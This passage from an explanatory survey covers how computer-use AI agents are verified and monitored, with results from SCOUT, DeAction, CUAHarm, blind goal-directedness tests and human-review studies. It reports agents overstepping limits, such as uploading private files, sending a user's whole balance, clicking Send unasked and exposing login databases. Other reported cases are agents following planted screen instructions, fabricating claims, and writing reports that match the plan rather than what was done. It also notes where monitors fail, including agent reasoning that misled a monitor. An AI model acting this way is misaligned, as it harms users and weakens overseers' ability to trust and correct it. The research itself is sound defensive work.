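Precision is the share of flagged criteria that were really unmet, and recall is the share of unmet criteria that the verifier flagged. SAURON had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97, for an F1 of 0.96. Gandalf, the best of the four other verifiers, reached an F1 of 0.92 at a higher cost. On a smaller test set, SAURON's F1 fell by 0.15 without access to the log. Removing the independent check of claims lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%, so most of the benefit came from having both sources.

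A second test used 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean version and one in which the researchers had inserted a fault, such as a fabricated claim. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean versions. Gandalf, given the full log, detected 74%, with 7% false alarms. The gap was much wider for writes that silently failed, where the log contains a normal-looking action but the state hasn't changed, as happens when a spreadsheet isn't saved. For these faults, SAURON's detection rate minus its false alarm rate was 1.00. Gandalf's was −0.10, meaning it flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones.

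These results may not carry over fully to agents that work through the screen. The assistant in these tests called software tools, so its log contained the exact data each tool returned. A computer-use agent's log would contain a screenshot of the account page, which the verifier would first have to read correctly. All the runs also came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8. Sanayei and colleagues caution that text an agent writes into a file could still mislead the models that check it.

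SAURON also handles missing evidence differently from VeriCUA. It has no undecided verdict for a criterion, so it marks any it can't confirm as unmet and notes for human reviewers that evidence was missing. That suits a strict acceptance test, but a training reward based on these verdicts could penalise an agent for work the agent did but the system failed to record.

Even with stricter evidence, the criteria can still be interpreted in different ways. SAURON's labels differed from the human labels on 65 criteria, and all but three of these differences came from how the criterion was interpreted. In 48 of them, SAURON applied a stricter interpretation than the annotators.

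### When the right answer changes during the run

State checks usually assume that the correct final state is fixed at the start. In ordinary work it may not be, because other people edit the same records. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, built tests in which a value changes after the application has shown it to the agent and before the agent acts on it. In one, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the correct amount is

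approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

Suppose the claim is for $900, the deductible is $100, and the limit falls from $700 to $600 during the run. The agent should approve $600. An agent that relies on its earlier screenshot will approve $700, and a script written for the original limit will mark that correct. EnvOS therefore scores the decision against the application's state when the agent commits it.

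The results depended on both the model and the information on the screen. In a clinic-booking task where an appointment's location changed, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 runs without notice, 2 of 16 with a reminder to check the source, and 15 of 16 when the review page showed the new location. But in the insurance task, it checked the policy again unprompted and succeeded in 10 of 10. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10 when the current policy appeared at the approval step, though this gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

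Before counting an agent's use of an old value as a failure, EnvOS checks that the test worked. It logs when the application served the page and, separately, when the harness delivered the frame to the model. If the change happened before the agent could have received the old value, or the promised notice never reached the model, the run is invalid. Even if the harness delivered the frame, the model may not have taken in the new value.

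Kadu and colleagues also tested the grader on deliberately corrupted run records. It accepted none of the 26 records that its testers had designed from the rules alone. In a set of 39 generated outside the system, it caught 25, while simple log checks caught 4. The 14 it missed are a reason to test a grader on corruptions that its developers didn't choose.

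## Monitoring for harmful or unrequested actions

The checks described so far mostly test whether the agent did what the user requested, so an agent can pass them and still cause harm along the way. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a PDF conversion task in which the agent uploaded the user's receipt to an outside service. A judge that checks only the converted file would pass this run. A monitor with a list of general dangers, such as deleted files and stolen passwords, might also pass it, because people often use websites to convert files.

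Harm can also result from a series of steps that each look innocent. For example, an agent that creates a folder called "upload" and copies pictures into it could be preparing to back them up or to steal them.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each action by whether it serves the user's instruction rather than someone else's, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and can reasonably count as a step towards the task. An action can meet all three conditions and still be clumsy or unsuccessful. In the spreadsheet task, opening the user's email fails this test even if it changes nothing on the computer.

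### Detecting malicious tasks from commands

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CUAHarm, a benchmark that measures how often agents carry out malicious requests and how often a monitor notices. It has 52 tasks that involve operating a computer, such as disabling the firewall, and 52 chatbot-style requests, such as writing fake news. The benchmark uses state checks to determine whether the agent succeeded. Working through a terminal, GPT-5 completed 42% of the computer tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90%.

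GPT-4o and three versions of Claude Sonnet served as monitors. They read the agent's commands step by step, and a single positive judgment was enough to flag the run. When they also received the task instruction and the agent's written reasoning, they flagged an average of 77% of the computer tasks, compared with about 94% of the chat-style requests to the same agents.

Tian and colleagues suggest that the computer tasks were harder to monitor because each command in a series can have several purposes, while a reply to a chat-style request is complete in itself. Refusals may also contribute to the gap. An agent that refuses often explains why, which makes the harmful request easier for the monitor to spot, and every agent refused more of the chat-style requests than of the computer tasks. But Mistral Large 2 refused only a third of the chat-style requests, and the monitors still flagged 87%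 of them, compared with 65% of its computer tasks.

When the monitors had only the commands, average detection fell to about 65%. This drop exaggerates the value of the reasoning, because the lower figure leaves out tasks that the agent refused immediately. For the three agents that hardly ever refused, the extra information improved detection by only two or three points on average. Some of that gain may come from the instruction, since one task openly asks for "unauthorized exfiltration". Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When an agent overheated a processor to force a shutdown, a monitor that read its reasoning mistook the run for a legitimate stress test, while one that had only the commands flagged it.

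Detection rose by up to 13% for the one agent in that test when the monitor summarised individual interactions and then combined the summaries into an overall report. Ning and colleagues later found a similar benefit for agents that work through the screen. Short written summaries of earlier steps improved detection compared with screenshots and reduced checking time from 18 to 11 seconds per step.

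Every task in CUAHarm was malicious, so the 77% score doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every run would score 100%. The researchers also wrote harmless versions of the computer tasks to find out whether one agent failed because it refused or because it wasn't able to do them. Running the monitors on those versions would show how often they raise false alarms.

### Harm that nobody asked for

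Agents can also cause harm when the user doesn't intend any. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied what they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior, and tested nine models on them in OSWorld's virtual machines.

| Pattern | Example | Agent showed the tendency | Agent carried out the undesired action |
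|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Posting the contents of a file that turns out to contain a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when the request is ambiguous | Running the wrong one of two scripts and deleting all the files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | Giving everyone access to confidential files in order to protect them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

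The researchers kept only tasks that reliably triggered the behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025 or earlier. Part of the difference between the two columns comes from the models' lack of skill. Qwen2.5-7B showed the tendency in 84.4% of tasks but carried out the undesired action in only 21.1%, so checking only outcomes would make the model's judgment look better than it was.

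A monitor would have to look in different places to notice these errors:

| Task | Where the problem appears | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the firewall to make the computer safer | In the instruction | General knowledge |
| Share agenda notes that include private remarks | On the screen, once the file is open | The whole document and the list of recipients |
| Run the script that tidies a folder | Inside the scripts, which agents often didn't open | The contents of both scripts |
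| Send Julia the money the user owes her | Nowhere on the screen | The amount owed |
| Fill in a tax form so as to pay as little as possible | Nowhere on the screen | The user's citizenship and any disability |

In the task with Julia, GPT-4.1 sent her the entire $2,350 in the user's checking account. A recording would show an ordinary, successful transfer, and the only sign of a problem is that the user never specified an amount.

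Shayegani and colleagues used o4-mini as a judge, and its verdicts matched the majority view of three people on 93.75% of 48 runs. The published precision and recall imply that the judge flagged all 30 runs that people had flagged and 3 of the other 18, a false alarm rate of 17%. All three false alarms involved contradictory or impossible goals. The judge tended to be stricter than people there when an agent started on an impossible task and then stopped. For example, one task was to crop an image to negative dimensions, and some agents opened the image before noticing the problem.

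For each task, the judge also had a note explaining what might go wrong, which a monitor in daily use wouldn't have. The 93.75% therefore measures how well a model recognises a mistake that someone has already described to it. Searching the agent's reasoning for admissions would be a poor substitute for the note, because GPT-4.1 showed the tendency in 76 tasks and never recognised the problem in 67 of them. In the other nine, it recognised the problem and went ahead anyway.

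### Working out the risks, then inspecting the machine

SCOUT, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a model to write its own criteria for task completion and safety. The model receives the instruction, the first screenshot and the agent's actions. It has no tools at this stage and doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, which may contain false claims. For the receipt, the safety criteria included the privacy risk of the upload.

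An investigating agent then checks the criteria on the machine, in the state the first agent left it. It has up to 20 turns to run commands, operate the screen and retrieve earlier screenshots. The Universal Verifier also searches for side effects in a separate pass, but it examines only the recording.

In one run, an agent changed file permissions, and the screenshots didn't show which files were affected. SCOUT inspected the machine and found that every user could now read hidden databases of login details, which were outside the scope of the task. In another run, the user had asked the agent only to add recipients to an email, but it clicked Send. SCOUT looked at the current screen and found a dialog confirming that the computer was sending the message.

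The researchers compared SCOUT with other verifiers on two safety benchmarks. All the verifiers in this table used GPT-5.6 Terra and received the same general safety criteria:

| Verifier | Evidence available | F1 for unsafe runs, AutoElicit-Bench | Accuracy, OS-Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 0.11 | 26.4% |
| ZeroGUI | All screenshots | 0.69 | 70.0% |
| VAGEN | Screenshots and the machine | 0.29 | 39.2% |
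| SCOUT | Screenshots and the machine, with its own criteria for each task | 0.75 | 76.4% |

Access to the machine was clearly not enough for accurate monitoring. VAGEN, adapted from the verifier that Cui and colleagues built to judge task success, had that access but did far worse than a judge that was simply given every screenshot. When SCOUT had to write its criteria and investigate within a single prompt, its F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.53, and it reasoned much less about the criteria. Deciding what to look for therefore seems to matter at least as much as access to the machine. Chen and colleagues report no test of SCOUT's criteria with screenshots alone, so the separate contribution of the tools is unknown.

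SCOUT's lead of about six points over ZeroGUI is also uncertain. The two verifiers judged different runs, because SCOUT needs a live machine. The safety labels on AutoElicit-Bench come from a model judge that works from the record, so if SCOUT finds harm that this judge missed, the discovery counts as an error. The tasks in OS-Blind are all built around unsafe outcomes, so accuracy on them barely measures false alarms. The difference in token use is clearer, with ZeroGUI using about 2.8 times as many as SCOUT.

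SCOUT was weaker at detecting sabotage. Chen and colleagues found that it relied too much on what had happened and too little on what the agent was trying to do. A failed attempt to damage the system may leave nothing for an inspection to find.

### Stopping an action or finding it afterwards

After a run, a reviewer can have the file permissions restored but can't recall a sent email. A live monitor can prevent the harm because it checks each action before the harness carries it out. However, it has to predict the action's effect, and each check lengthens the gap between observation and action. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, scores how early a detector gives a warning, because a late one is useful only for investigation.

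A live monitor should often be able to give early warning. In tests by Shayegani and colleagues, blind goal-directedness first appeared at about the third step on average, in runs of up to 15 steps. But their judge worked from completed runs, and a live monitor would have had less evidence that early in a run.

Ning and colleagues' live monitor, DeAction, starts with a quick check that approves obviously routine actions. The rest go to a slower analysis, which checks the screenshot for planted instructions, predicts what the input would do and compares the likely result with the user's request. If DeAction rejects an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then propose a different action.

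DeAction, using GPT-5.1 Thinking, caught 76.8% of the 1,000 unacceptable actions in a set of 2,264 human-labelled actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. It was best at detecting when an agent obeyed planted instructions, and weaker at detecting mistakes that the agent made on its own. In live runs with a faster model, DeAction took an average of 7.2 seconds per step, slightly longer than the whole gap that Xu measured between screenshot and input. A harness that uses such a monitor should check the screen again after the monitor finishes.

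Chen and colleagues also tried SCOUT as a live monitor, in a preliminary experiment with a small model as both agent and monitor. Blocking actions that SCOUT flagged as unsafe reduced the share of unsafe runs from 30.2% to 19.8%. The share was 17.2% when SCOUT reviewed each run afterwards, the machine was reset, and the agent tried again with the feedback. Retrying works well on a test machine, where a reset undoes the harm of the first attempt, but few real systems can be reset this way.

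### False alarms when 1 run in 1,000 is harmful

Most tests of monitors contain a far higher share of harmful runs than ordinary use probably does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. As with a judge's passes, the share of alerts that are genuine depends on how common harmful runs are, as well as on the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags (d) and the share of harmless runs that it flags (f).

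Abbasi and colleagues measured d and f for AlignmentCheck, a monitor prompt from Meta, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used two collections of finished runs by agents that call software tools, so the monitor read lists of actions and no screenshots. With their rates, 10,000 runs that include 10 harmful ones would give these results:

| Collection | d | f | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Genuine alerts |
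|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 9 | 380 | 2.3% |
| AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 9 | 3,127 | 0.3% |

At the better rates, a team that spends ten minutes on each alert would need about 65 hours to find nine harmful runs. Reviewing all 10,000 runs at that pace would take nearly 1,700 hours, so the monitor is still useful as a filter if reviewers stay attentive through hundreds of false alarms.

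For half the alerts to be genuine, the monitor could flag only about 0.09% of harmless runs, or 1 in 1,100. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor is this accurate, a tester would need about 3,400 harmless runs with no false alarms, and the AgentDojo collection had only 392. The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless runs are tested. One simple detector flagged 12% of ordinary AgentDrift runs but 39% of the harmless runs that were harder to tell from attacks.

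Checking every action multiplies the opportunities for error. *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) compares this with checking only the actions that change something lasting, such as saving a record or sending a message. If a monitor wrongly flags a share e of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

DeAction's published results imply that it wrongly flags about 6.8% of acceptable actions. In a run of 40 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 94%. If only two of the actions make lasting changes and the monitor checks only those, the chance falls to 13%. But that monitor would not check the agent's opening of the user's email, because reading a message may not make a lasting change.

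The harm a false alarm does also depends on how the system responds to it. DeAction only sends the agent back to reconsider, and it did little harm to success rates on ordinary OSWorld tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, while two other agents improved slightly. If every alarm stopped the run until a person responded, the same error rate would make the agent very tiresome to use.

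### Instructions planted on the screen

A screenshot can contain text that someone wrote to influence the agent, such as a comment in budget.xlsx with an instruction to email the file to an outside address. The model receives this text along with the user's request and may follow it, a problem known as indirect prompt injection. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

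Anthropic trains its models to resist planted instructions and runs classifiers that scan screenshots and other tool results for them. When a classifier detects a possible planted instruction, it steers the model to check whether it really came from the user before acting on it. This check is less suitable for an agent that runs unattended, and developers can ask Anthropic to turn it off. The company still recommends an isolated machine with few privileges, a list of permitted websites, no access to sensitive data and human confirmation of important actions. Its documentation gives no detection or false alarm rates for the classifiers.

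Ning and colleagues compared PromptArmor, another tool that screens the input, with DeAction, which checks the proposed action as well as the screen. On a set of high-risk tasks with planted instructions, attacks on the agent OpenCUA-72B succeeded 32% of the time with no defence, 26% with PromptArmor and 2% with DeAction. Anthropic's classifiers may do better or worse than PromptArmor, but the result is a good reason to check actions even when a tool already screens the input.

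Measuring these attacks also requires judgment, because an agent that doesn't follow a planted instruction may have ignored it or never read it. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test with Android apps, uses a model judge for runs whose outcome can't be determined from the phone's final state. A human expert agreed with the judge on 70 of 76 such runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the planted text before it stopped.

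## What people catch when they watch or review a run

Most of the checks described so far depend on people at some point, whether to label the runs that researchers use to test judges, follow up a monitor's alerts or settle the cases that a verifier leaves undecided. A recording protects the user only if the person reviewing it notices what went wrong.

### Errors missed in Magentic-UI's traces

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft web agent. Its standard display, or trace, lists the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

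In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch or intervene. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out a family's saving from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the text log, which listed three items as added to the cart, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

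The second study tried three shorter displays. Participants looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was right.

| Display | Content | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
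| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants were least accurate on wrong answers when they used the flowchart, which emphasises the process most.

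In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
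| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

These differences are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For the time taken to catch a wrong answer, g was −0.65, a medium-sized improvement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. The time saving over all answers was smaller (g = −0.29).

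Accuracy improved much less than confidence. The effect on accuracy was 0.18 and came entirely from people wrongly rejecting fewer right answers than with the original display. The effect on confidence was 0.56 overall and 0.85 when participants missed an error. The checklist may have contributed, because the researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

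With either display, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 46%. WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o had about the same rate on the 140 runs in CUAVerifierBench, though the tasks were different. People may do worse in everyday use, because many of these participants checked answers by redoing the task themselves.

### Stepping in while the agent works

A person supervising a run live has to keep up with the agent, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce actions and explanations faster than a person can review them. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to them.

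In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided work between the person and the agent and in how closely the person stayed involved. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often participants encountered problematic actions than how well they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants were not correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible.

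A tester who counts only bad outcomes could credit the supervisor with catching errors that the agent never made. It is better to record both how many problematic actions occurred and what share of them the supervisor stopped. Participants' comments suggest that this share depends partly on how easily people can recognise that a risky moment needs a decision. An estimated ticket price in the middle of a calculation is harder to recognise than a payment button.

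Asking users which failures they have experienced can't establish how many they miss. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible. This may be because people who overlooked a failure don't know they experienced it.

### High confidence after the wrong check

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues used a programming experiment to measure more directly how confident people are when they miss an error. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described continuing to prompt an agent and approve its actions without really evaluating the work. They then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, which made it wrong but did not cause it to fail the automatic checks. The researchers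 warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check:

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
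| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |

In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer checking probably helps, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained six people, so this result is tentative.

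The 39% figure shouldn't be applied to screen recordings, because the tasks required knowledge of Python and success varied from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. Reviewers of recordings may also tend to do more checking of a kind that can't reveal the error. A reviewer of the spreadsheet task could replay the last minute of video three times, see 1,450 in B7 each time, and become more confident that the agent saved the file. Opening the file would show whether it did. Some screen errors, such as typing in the wrong cell, should be easier to recognise than faulty code, but a reviewer who has only the recording can't try a new test.

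### How developers review agents' work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the users came from one company. The developers rarely watched an agent work, and those who did mostly glanced at its log. They tended to give agents small tasks, which made it easier to wait for the result. They put most of their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards.

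Some read every line of important code. To save time, though, many relied on one or more of these assumptions:

- The agent did what its plan described.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the output or the agent's explanation will reveal any problem.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent in an area the developer doesn't know.

The first assumption is especially risky if the developer also relies on the agent's final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, reports and action logs from thousands of real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to only about one action in eleven, and a model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A report that matches the plan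 is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed it.

Reports were equally incomplete whether or not a person later had to correct the work, so a reviewer can't take an incomplete report as a sign that the work needs correcting. These were also coding agents, but a computer-use agent's closing message is likewise its own account of what it did.

### Live view, video, step list or summary

The time needed to review a run varies greatly with the form of the record. The estimates in this table are for a one-hour run with 250 steps:

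| Method | Time | What the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watching live | One hour | Anything that happens during a lapse in attention, and changes that never appear on the screen |
| Replaying the video | One hour at normal speed, plus pauses | Exact inputs, the agent's reasoning, and changes that never appear on the screen |
| Reading a step list with screenshots | About 20 minutes, at five seconds a step | Events between screenshots, and important steps among many routine ones |
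| Reading the agent's summary | Probably a minute or two | Most of the actions, and any error the agent didn't notice or report |

Most steps in a run don't matter for checking the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web runs with an average of 12 steps and found that only about three steps per run were needed to verify the result. Their tool, HANSEL, picks out the relevant pages and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches applied. An ordinary link may open the same page without those settings, so the reviewer can't tell, for example, whether the agent chose the cheapest flat in the right city. In a study with 14 people, the tool reduced the time they spent on tasks they completed correctly.

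A selection like this can also leave out the page with the error. HANSEL found 86% of the pages researchers had marked as evidence, so it missed about one in seven. The full record should remain available, and the reviewer should consult it when the selection has no evidence for a requirement.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* describes a helpful procedure for reviewing long runs. Reviewers put the action list beside the screenshots from before and after each action and looked for the first error that materially reduced the chance of success, ignoring harmless exploration. They also noted whether the task was already complete before the agent stopped, and sent ambiguous cases for a second review. This method is for runs already known to have failed. When nobody knows whether a run failed, the reviewer should start from the user's requirements and look for evidence that each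 was met, because the steps may all look reasonable even in a failed run.

### Reviewing 200 one-hour recordings

Suppose a tester has 200 one-hour recordings, and in one of them the agent did something seriously wrong. Watching them all at normal speed takes 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. At four times normal speed it takes 50 hours. A random 5% sample contains 10 recordings and takes 10 hours, but the chance that it misses the bad run is

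1 − 10/200 = 0.95

or 95%. Even if 10 of the 200 runs were bad, the sample would miss all of them about 59% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including a single bad run, the tester would need to sample 190 recordings.

Reviewers can miss the problem even when they watch the bad run. If they catch 54% of errors, as in the third Magentic-UI study, watching every run at normal speed gives a 54% chance of finding the problem, and watching only the 5% sample gives a chance of less than 3%.

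The 200 hours are probably an underestimate as well, since careful reviewers pause and go back. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of similar tasks, then swapped the instructions to create failures. Reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking these failures, and the recordings lasted 166 hours. At that ratio, 200 hours of video would take about 256 hours to review. But the review time is exactly 15 minutes per recording, so it may be a standard allowance rather than a measurement.

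Reviewers can have doubts even about human demonstrations. Lù and colleagues also had reviewers check the 850 recordings against their original instructions, and excluded 327 human demonstrations because they couldn't resolve the reviewers' concerns.

None of these studies tested faster playback. At four times normal speed, a dialog that was open for three seconds is visible for three quarters of a second, and a half-second message for an eighth of a second. Since agents spend most of a run waiting for the model, it may be better to skip the periods when the screen doesn't change and play the rest at normal speed. If those periods make up 80% of each recording, 40 hours of video remain, compared with 50 hours at four times speed. The software that skips them must detect even small changes, such as a new figure in one cell.

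A model judge could also choose which recordings people watch. On the harder part of AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of the failures and wrongly rejected 28% of the successes. At those rates, it would send reviewers about 57 of the 200 recordings, and there would be a 90% chance that these included the bad run. A random sample of the same size would have only about a 28% chance of including it. If reviewers caught 54% of the errors sent to them, they would have about a 49% chance of finding the bad run, nearly as high as if they watched every recording.

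That estimate assumes that people spot the errors the judge flags at least as well as they spot other errors, and that the judge does as well on real agent failures as on swapped instructions. The tester can check both assumptions by adding some recordings with known errors and counting how many the judge flags and how many of those the reviewers catch. Reviewing a small random sample of the runs the judge passed would help reveal common kinds of error it overlooks, but would probably miss a rare one.
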